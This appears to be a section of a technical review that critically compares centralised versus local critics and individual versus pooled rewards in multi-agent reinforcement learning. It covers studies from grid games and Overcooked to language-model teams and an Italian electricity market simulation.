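A comparison in *Quantum Frog* (Mankarious, 2026) shows how easily a critic can get credit for the effects of other changes. Two frogs must cross an 8-by-8 grid of moving cars, and the team succeeds only if both reach the far side. Independent deep Q-networks (IDQN) trained each frog on its own reward, while MAPPO trained both frogs on the sum of their rewards.

| Cars | Both frogs cross, IDQN (%) | Both frogs cross, MAPPO (%) |
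|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 24.4 | 58.5 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 27.0 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 17.0 |

Mankarious credits the centralised critic with stabilising training. However, the two methods differ in several other ways:

- IDQN learns action values from stored experience, while MAPPO learns policies from fresh data.
- IDQN uses individual rewards, while MAPPO uses pooled ones.
- IDQN trained with two slow cars for 200,000 steps, while MAPPO trained with four cars of mixed speeds for 300,000 steps.

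The critic can't have helped by supplying missing information either, because both frogs observe the whole board. Mankarious acknowledges that the critic receives the same input as the frogs.

The game also seems to require little coordination. A single frog trained alone crossed in 95.2% of games with one car. If two frogs each followed that policy without getting in each other's way, both would cross in at least 90.4% of games, because each would fail in only 4.8%. This is well above MAPPO's 75%. IDQN's four training runs ranged from 10.5% to 79.0%, so the best independent pair beat MAPPO. This version of IDQN was unreliable, but the experiment doesn't show that a centralised critic would fix the problem.

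### Learned shaping in Simple Spread

Akella (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from a small experiment in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*. Three agents had to spread out to cover three landmarks without colliding. Akella trained them with MAPPO, IPPO, and an independent method in which each agent also had a small network that learned an extra reward from local observations. Each method had three runs of 5,000 episodes.

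| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.273 |
| IPPO | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| Independent agents with learned shaping | −24.20 | 0.888 |

Akella infers that decentralised learning has a fundamental limit that better reward design can't overcome. But the agents with by far the best score covered the fewest landmarks, although the task is to cover them.

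The paper defines the task reward as the negative of the agents' distances to their nearest landmarks, minus collision penalties, so it can't be higher than zero. MAPPO's score of 1.92 must therefore include shaping bonuses. MAPPO and IPPO received 0.5 points for each covered landmark, plus a bonus for approaching landmarks. The paper doesn't give the formula for the approach bonus.

The coverage bonus should have helped IPPO more. If the agents received it at every step and the coverage figures are averages per step, it added 12.0 points per 25-step episode to IPPO's score and 3.4 to MAPPO's. MAPPO would then have had to gain about 34 points on IPPO through shorter distances, fewer collisions and the unspecified bonus. Alternatively, the reported scores may not include the same bonuses for every method. According to the paper's text, all three methods received the hand-made bonuses, but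 its table of settings doesn't list them for the agents with learned shaping.

Akella suggests that MAPPO's agents gave up coverage for better positions overall. This doesn't fit the stated reward, since an agent minimises its distance to a landmark by standing on it. With an average coverage of 0.273, MAPPO's agents covered no landmark at least 73% of the time. The score is also a poor measure of learning. Before training, MAPPO's returns ranged from about −20 to +19 depending on the random seed, so at least one untrained team scored far higher than the trained teams' average.

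The comparison has other problems:

- MAPPO had a higher learning rate than the independent methods and reused each batch four times instead of three.
- The reported effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 9 points, roughly ten times the largest variation between runs. Akella may have calculated them from individual episodes, which would not be independent evidence about the training methods.
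- The paper says that learned shaping improved coverage by 7.5% over IPPO, but coverage actually fell by that amount, from 0.960 to 0.888.

The theoretical argument also overstates the difficulty. The paper claims that an agent must consider $2^{(|A|^{n-1})}$ combinations of its teammates' actions, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $n$ the number of agents. For two teammates with five actions each, this formula gives $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, but they have only $5^2=25$ joint actions. The agents don't have to list these 25 either, because a local critic learns their average effect from experience.

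Akella's results suggest that this shaping network didn't help independent agents in this task. They don't show that decentralised reward shaping can't work, or that MAPPO's agents performed the task better. Papoudakis and colleagues found almost no difference between IPPO and MAPPO in their version of Spread. Finding out whether the gap in Akella's experiment is real would require scoring the trained agents again on the task reward alone.

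### Rewards written by a language model

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, avoided this problem by training every team with the same version of MAPPO and scoring it without the shaping. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote reward functions as code, tested them in training runs and revised them. In the main method, it also received measurements of which actions a reward encouraged and how the reward divided credit between the agents.

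The experiments used three tasks, each with two agents. Two were kitchens from Overcooked, a cooking game in which the team earns 20 points for each correct soup it delivers. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, so one must pass ingredients to the other. In Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks have separate kitchens that suit them to different jobs. The third task was a foraging game in which the agents had to lift each item together. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

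| Reward used in training | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Hand-made shaping, shared by both agents | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Language model with training statistics | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Language model with tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Language model with tools and incentive measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

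Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The best reward's lead over hand-made shaping in Forced Coordination had a 95% confidence interval from −8.8 to 50.3 points. After twice as much training, the best reward led the one based on training statistics by only 4.9 points, with an interval from −13.7 to 28.0. Its clearest benefit was faster learning. Urgun and Gungor ran each language-model search only once, so another search might have produced a better or worse reward.

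Changing how credit was divided between the agents had a much larger effect. This version of MAPPO keeps a separate reward for each agent, so the designer can move a bonus from one agent to the other without changing the team's total. In the best reward for Forced Coordination, the cook received 4.5 points for putting an ingredient into the pot, and the supplier who had passed it received 1.5. When Urgun and Gungor gave all 6 points to the cook, the average return fell by 67.7 points, to 0.4, and useful ingredients placed in the pot fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The return also fell to 0.4 when they gave all the hand-made shaping to the agent who took the rewarded action.

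The supplier still received half the reward for each delivered soup, so it had a reason to help in the long run. But deliveries are rare early in training, so without a share of the bonus the supplier gets little feedback that passing ingredients is useful. The centralised critic, which received both agents' observations, didn't solve this problem within the training budget. If every agent had received the team's total reward, as in standard MAPPO, moving the bonus would have made no difference.

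The game's original reward shaping also encouraged the wrong behaviour. It gave 5 points for picking up any cooked soup, but only soups with three onions earned points when delivered. The agents could start cooking after adding one onion, and they learned to do this to collect the bonus. In 150 test episodes, they delivered 407 soups and earned no points for delivery. Of those soups, 386 contained a single onion.

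Penalising incomplete soups removed the false incentive, but the agents stopped delivering soups and their return was zero. They also needed enough guidance to discover the right behaviour. When the language model added shared credit for useful ingredients and a small penalty for picking up a dish too early, the return in the development run rose to 110.7. A later version, which also rewarded the supplier when a partner collected a correct soup, reached 128.7.

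A follow-up, *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026), tested whether a language model could write one reward for a whole family of tasks. The model developed each reward on three scenarios, and Urgun then used that reward unchanged to train new MAPPO agents on two others, with ten runs each. The win rate rose from 27.3% with the game's default shaping to 96.1% in the battle of 10 marines against 11, and from 74.6% to 83.6% in battles with randomly chosen units. Returns in two new Overcooked kitchens rose by 58.2% and 52.5%.

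The learner stayed the same, so the gain of 69 percentage points in the first battle came from the reward alone. Tessera and colleagues had found no advantage for MAPPO over IPPO in that battle. Still, the default shaping may have been a weak comparison in Overcooked, because Urgun kept it at full strength throughout training, while the standard setup gradually removes it. One of the two test battles had also appeared in pilot experiments, so it was not completely new to the researcher.

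### Training without a hand-made reward

*Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward with a goal, such as reducing the enemies' total health to zero. The method trains one network to represent an observation together with an action, and another to represent a goal. The networks learn to place each observation and action close to a situation that the agent reached later in the same episode, and further from situations in other episodes.

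The distance between an action and the real goal then indicates how likely the action is to lead there. The critic uses minus this distance as its action value:

$$Q(o,a,g)=-\big\lVert\phi(o,a)-\psi(g)\big\rVert,$$

where $o$ is the observation, $g$ is the goal, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the two networks. Subtracting the average value over the agent's possible actions gives an advantage, which PPO uses in the normal way. In the multi-agent version, every agent has a local critic and the agents share parameters.

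Over ten runs per task, this contrastive method matched IPPO with hand-made rewards in StarCraft-style battles. In Connector, a game in which agents must draw paths across a grid without blocking one another, both methods won about 91% of games with three agents. With ten agents, the contrastive method won 46.2% and IPPO won 39.3%. With 23 agents, the contrastive method won 10.7% and IPPO won 0.6%. IPPO did better in a robot navigation task with continuous actions.

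Osman and colleagues suggest that the contrastive critic works better when successes are rare and distant. Reward pooling is another possible explanation for the Connector results. IPPO received the sum of all the agents' rewards, so its signal probably became noisier as the team grew, while the contrastive method measured each agent's own distance from its target. However, a goal based on the team's average distance also worked reasonably well with ten agents, which suggests that pooling isn't the whole explanation.

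The method still needs a designer to choose the goal, although this choice seems to matter less than the choice of reward. The researchers compared several reasonable rewards and goals in Connector and in one type of battle, and performance varied much more between the rewards than between the goals. Their results show that independent agents can learn without a hand-made reward. They didn't test a version with a centralised critic, so the results don't show whether extra information in training would help these agents.

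### Crossing the critic with the reward

To separate the effects of the critic and the reward, researchers would have to train four kinds of team on the same game, one for each combination of critic and reward. The table shows where existing studies of social dilemmas have tested each combination.

| | Individual rewards | Pooled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Local critic** | Guo and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
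| **Centralised critic** | Yang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |

Neither study covers all four combinations, and the results can't simply be put together because the games and training settings differ.

All four teams should use the same version of PPO, the same amount of data and the same rule for parameter sharing, and the researchers should tune each combination with equal care. With individual rewards, the centralised critic should predict a separate value for each agent. It should also receive the agents' histories, since a critic that sees only the state could introduce its own bias. Any shaping should be identical for all four teams. After training, the researchers should score every team on the sum of the agents' task rewards, excluding bonuses.

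Let $Y$ be that score, with subscripts for the critic (L for local, C for centralised) and the reward (I for individual, P for pooled). The effect of centralising the critic is $Y_{CI}-Y_{LI}$ with individual rewards and $Y_{CP}-Y_{LP}$ with pooled ones. The difference between these two effects,

$$(Y_{CP}-Y_{LP})-(Y_{CI}-Y_{LI}),$$

shows whether a centralised critic helps more when agents share their rewards. A comparison like the one in *Quantum Frog* measures only $Y_{CP}-Y_{LI}$, which combines the effects of the critic and the reward, even if the learning algorithm is the same.

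In Commons Harvest, the theory predicts that teams with individual rewards will overharvest, whichever critic they use. If the centralised critic prevented this, the cause would have to be something the theory of exact gradients leaves out, such as errors in the learned critics. With pooled rewards, teams with either critic should have a reason to preserve the apples, and any remaining gap between them would show how much the centralised critic helps a team learn to do so.

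The experiment would need more runs than most studies use. If returns varied as much as they did in Clean Up at $w=0.5$, detecting a difference of 300 points between two teams would take about 20 runs of each (for 80% power at the 5% significance level). Detecting a difference of the same size between the critic's two effects would take about 40. The researchers could also add teams that share only part of their rewards, since independent learners in Clean Up did better at $w=0.5$ than with individual or fully pooled rewards.

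## Studies of language-model teams, market models and unfamiliar teammates

In most of the experiments so far, similar agents chose from a short list of actions in a game that researchers could run millions of times. Teams of language models are harder to train because each action is a whole piece of text, each attempt is slow and expensive, and the members may be different models with different jobs.

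### Local and centralised critics for language models

In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small language models to divide a task without reading each other's work. In the coding task, one model writes a helper function and the other writes the main function, which can call the helper. The training program joins the two functions, tests the result and reports any failures. Each model can revise its own function once after this report. Both models receive the same reward.

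The policy gradient treats a whole response as one action. A language model writes in small units called tokens, so the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)=\prod_{\mu}\pi_i\big(a_{i,\mu}\mid h_i,\,a_{i,<\mu}\big).$$

Here $h_i$ is everything in model $i$'s own conversation so far, and $a_{i,<\mu}$ is the part of the response it has already written.

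The critics are also language models, with an output that estimates future reward. One version has a local critic for each agent, and the other has a single joint-history critic. Both use the same learning rates and the same advantage calculation, so they form a matched pair.

A third method, MAGRPO, has no critic. At each turn it samples $K$ joint responses from the same point, follows each to the end and uses the average return as the baseline. With $n$ agents and $H$ turns, one episode takes $nK(K^H-1)/(K-1)$ responses. For two agents and $K=4$, that is 40 responses over two turns and 680 over four. Liu and colleagues therefore reduced $K$ to 2 for their four-turn tasks, which cut the number to 60.

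The table gives average scores over five training runs, as percentages. The last column is for a single larger model trained with its own critic.

| Task | Turns | No critic (MAGRPO) | Local critics | Centralised critic | One larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a Reddit post | 1 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Expand an abstract into an introduction | 1 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
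| Write code (pass rate) | 2 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 62.5 |
| Build letters in Minecraft (match with the plan) | 4 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 | 49.8 |
| Build a house in Minecraft (match with the plan) | 4 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 | 55.9 |

The single model had only one turn on every task, so its scores on the last three tasks aren't directly comparable with the teams'.

Local critics did as well as the centralised critic on the writing tasks but did worse on the others. In the house task, where the agents also have to fight off spiders, the agents kept 86.4% of their health with the centralised critic and 43.8% with local critics.

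The theory predicts the tie on the writing tasks. Both models receive the same post or abstract and write once, so the joint history adds nothing to either agent's own history, and exact local and centralised critics would give identical baselines.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures on longer tasks to non-stationarity, which makes a local critic's errors build up over several turns. In the coding task, the reward can also change abruptly, since one wrong token can break a program.

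MAGRPO beat the local critics on all three longer tasks without using a critic, learning instead from the rewards the team actually received. The local-critic method relies on the critic's prediction after a single turn, so errors in the critic may have hurt it more than the lack of centralised information did. The comparison doesn't settle this, because MAGRPO computes its baseline by restarting both agents from the same joint situation, which independent learners can't do. A better test would train both kinds of critic on full returns and use them only as baselines.

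The test sets were very small. There were 16 programming problems, so the 16-point gap between the two critics amounts to two or three problems. Each Minecraft score comes from only two building plans. Repeating the training five times shows how much the results vary between runs, but not whether they would hold for other problems.

In this study, the centralised critic also required less training time and memory than the local critics, because each critic is a full language model and the centralised method uses one instead of two. Training on the coding task with the centralised critic took 11.1 hours on an H200 processor and 107 gigabytes of memory, compared with 13.4 hours and 126 gigabytes with local critics. MAGRPO took 4.5 hours and 94 gigabytes.

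All these teams learned from a shared reward. Liu, Liang and colleagues argue in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that individual rewards would require a complex design for each agent. In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025) replaced the joint reward with local ones in a writing team with centralised training. The quality score fell from 98.7% to 94.0%, and the team needed 12.1 turns instead of 8.3. They didn't compare local and centralised critics.

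### Belief-conditioned critics

A joint-history critic for language models has to find the few relevant facts in two long conversations. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) gives the critic a short summary from each agent instead of the conversations.

In one of their tasks, two agents build a bridge in Minecraft from opposite sides of a gap. Some pillars in the gap are safe supports and others are dangerous, and each agent sees only nearby squares. A small recurrent network encodes what an agent has seen and what its partner has told it as a vector $c_i$. Chen and colleagues call this vector a belief, although it is not a probability distribution over states. They train the network to predict which pillars are safe and what kind of action the partner will take next, and check these predictions after each episode against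 the true map and the partner's actual behaviour.

The critic then receives both summaries, and the advantage is

$$W=r+\gamma V(c_1',c_2')-V(c_1,c_2).$$

Unlike a history-state critic, this critic receives neither the true state nor the full conversations. The state affects it only through the training of the summaries. Chen and colleagues prove that nothing is lost if the summaries contain everything relevant to future reward, and that any function of the summaries can serve as a baseline for the full return without biasing the gradient. But the second proof doesn't cover their algorithm, which uses the critic's prediction in place of later rewards. If a summary omits something important, the updates can be biased, much as they can be with a state critic.

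The experiments compared this method with the centralised joint-history critic from the earlier study. Every agent started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The table gives answer scores for the two search tasks and success rates for the other tasks, as percentages averaged over five runs.

| Task | Test cases | One model trained alone | Pair with joint-history critic | Pair with belief summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
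| Gather resources in Minecraft | 7 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Build a bridge in Minecraft | 3 | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Search English and Chinese sources | 30 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Combine text passages and tables | 15 | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Operate a simulated phone | 15 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Reorganise files | 13 | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

The pairs with belief summaries did best on every task, but these agents also received their own summaries as an input to their policies and kept the summary network after training. They may have done better because they had more useful information while acting, not because their critic was more accurate. Chen and colleagues also tested versions trained to make only one of the two predictions, and these scored between the other two methods on all six tasks. This shows that both predictions help, but the summaries still went to both the agents and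 the critic. To separate the effects, the researchers would have to give the summaries to the critic alone. They also didn't test local critics.

Dividing information between agents hurt performance in the file task. One agent can only inspect files and the other can only change them, and the editor can't move or delete a file until the turn after its partner has reported the file's location. A single model with both sets of commands did better than the pair with a joint-history critic. The critic had access to both agents' histories during training, but the editor still had to wait for its partner's message. With better summaries, the pair did better than the single model.

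The phone task has 15 test cases, so the 18-point gain amounts to fewer than three cases. The bridge score comes from three maps and counts any connected bridge as a success, so it doesn't measure how often the agents built next to dangerous pillars.

### A market of competing companies

*EU-ETS under attack?* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified simulation of Italy's electricity market to study what would happen if the country removed the carbon price from the bids of some gas plants, as a 2026 decree proposes. The simulation runs from 2025 to 2040 and includes 16 power companies. Each company learns how much to invest in solar panels, wind farms, gas plants and batteries, with its own profit as its reward. Another agent represents a policymaker who tries to reduce costs and emissions.

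The main simulations use IPPO without parameter sharing. Each company's critic receives the same information as the company, namely its own portfolio, public market data and general conditions. MAPPO was also trained for comparison, with a critic that receives every agent's observations. This critic compresses each agent's observations to eight numbers, combines them and predicts each agent's own return separately, so the agents' rewards are not pooled.

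In theory, with exact gradients, this should make no difference to the companies' incentives, and the results were similar. Removing the carbon price lowered total costs slightly and raised emissions substantially with both methods. (In the main IPPO simulations of the same market design, costs fell by 8.8% and emissions rose by 24.6%.) The methods differed more in which technologies the companies chose. IPPO led to more solar power and MAPPO to more offshore wind, while the choice between three-hour and eight-hour batteries varied with the random seed.

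Two features of the experiment may have kept the gap small. Each company already receives a lot of public information, so its rivals' private data may add little. The researchers also set $\lambda$ to 0.995, so updates depended mostly on the profits the companies actually earned. In the language-model experiments, where local critics failed, updates used the critic's prediction after a single turn.

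Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the methods in only one of their four market designs, with three seeds for each policy, and report no statistical test of the difference. Nobody knows the best joint behaviour in this market either. The companies kept earning positive profits, whereas perfect competition should bring profits close to zero. The researchers give several possible reasons, including the small number of companies, implicit coordination and the limits of the training methods. Two methods with the same expected gradients could easily reach the same poor outcome, so their agreement doesn't show that the outcome is realistic.

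In the market model, unlike in the language-model study, the centralised critic was more demanding than the local critics. The local critics are small networks whose total memory grows in proportion to the number of companies, while the centralised critic's memory needs grew faster. According to Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues, this limits the use of cautious training settings such as large batches, which matter for stable learning with many agents. MAPPO also has more settings to tune, and it needed an extra step to put the agents' returns on a common scale so that no single agent dominated the shared critic.

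### Playing with unfamiliar teammates

Agents that train together can develop habits that work only with each other. Suppose two pairs of agents learn to play Dec-Tiger without listening. One pair always opens the left door and the other always opens the right. Each pair earns −15 on average. If the pairs swap partners, the two agents in each new pair always open different doors and earn −100.

LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, tested whether independent learners have this problem in a game with two drones and two observers. The drones chase moving targets and recharge their batteries by catching them. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones can see it too, even if it is outside their own field of view.

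IPPO agents all learned at the same time and kept the same teammates throughout training. LeRoy and Kolb compared them with a team in which each of the four agents had three policies, trained with PPO, A2C and a deep Q-network. One policy per agent was picked at random for each episode, so each policy practised with many combinations of teammates. This team trained for 9 million steps instead of 3 million, to give each policy about as much practice as an IPPO agent. In each episode of the final test, an agent trained with a fourth algorithm, double deep Q-learning, replaced one member of the team. None of the others had trained with it.

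| Training method | Score with familiar teammates | Score with an unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 125 ± 142 | 129 ± 154 |
| Rotating teammates | 153 ± 157 | 175 ± 180 |
| PPO with shared parameters | −4 ± 25 | 6 ± 36 |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations. IPPO's average score didn't fall when the unfamiliar agent joined. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that the agents had learned the game and not just their partners' habits. They suggest that non-stationarity helped, because agents can't easily rely on teammates that keep changing during training.

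This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Three of the four team members were still familiar, and the paper doesn't report how much reward those three could have obtained without help. The game may also need few arbitrary conventions, since a drone can chase any target it can see, no matter which drone spotted it. In Dec-Tiger, non-stationarity wouldn't stop two agents from settling on the same door, because when either agent starts to favour a door, the other has a reason to favour it too.

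The results leave open whether rotation helps. LeRoy and Kolb call its 45-point lead statistically insignificant because the standard deviations are large and overlap. But significance also depends on the number of test episodes, which they don't report. The lead would be about 1.9 standard errors with 100 independent episodes per method, and 3.8 with 400. Several separate training runs would also be needed to show that the difference came from the training method.

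The team with shared parameters scored about zero even with familiar teammates. It hadn't learned to play, so its low score with the new agent doesn't show that it had learned the wrong habits. LeRoy and Kolb used one network for both drones and another for both observers. Sharing networks in this way often helps in other benchmarks, so poor settings may partly explain the result.

They didn't test a centralised critic. In theory, an exact centralised critic gives the same expected gradient as a local one, so it would neither cause nor prevent reliance on a partner's habits. Varying the teammates during training does change that gradient, because each agent then learns what works on average across different partners. McAlinden and colleagues trained centralised critics with changing teammates, but they didn't include local critics.

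### When training data can't be pooled

A centralised critic needs data from every agent in one place. Competing companies are unlikely to provide it, one reason Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues chose IPPO. They could still run MAPPO because they had every company's data in their simulation. Real companies that trained their own trading programs would have to show their portfolios to whoever ran the critic. The same problem arises when robots from different owners share a warehouse, or when a language model works with another company's model and can read its messages but not its private instructions.

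The lack of a simulator matters less if all the agents have the same owner. If robots can upload their records at the end of a shift, the owner can train a joint-history critic on what they observed. The owner would have to do this often, because the policy gradient requires data from the current policies. A critic that uses the true state is harder to train this way, because the robots' records don't include the state unless extra sensors measure it.

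Agents with separate owners may lose more than a centralised critic. They probably can't share parameters, and parameter sharing mattered far more than the critic in Yu and colleagues' StarCraft experiments. Each agent will also learn from its own reward unless the owners agree otherwise, and learning from individual rewards was often enough to prevent cooperation in Guo and colleagues' social dilemmas.

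However, owners can share rewards without sharing observations. After each step, each agent would only have to report one number, which the others could add to their own rewards with whatever weight the owners had agreed. The agents would remain independent learners with local critics. A company could exaggerate its losses to make the other agents more helpful, so the owners would have to trust each other's numbers. Actual payments between the companies would reduce this problem, since a company that wanted more help would have to pay for it.
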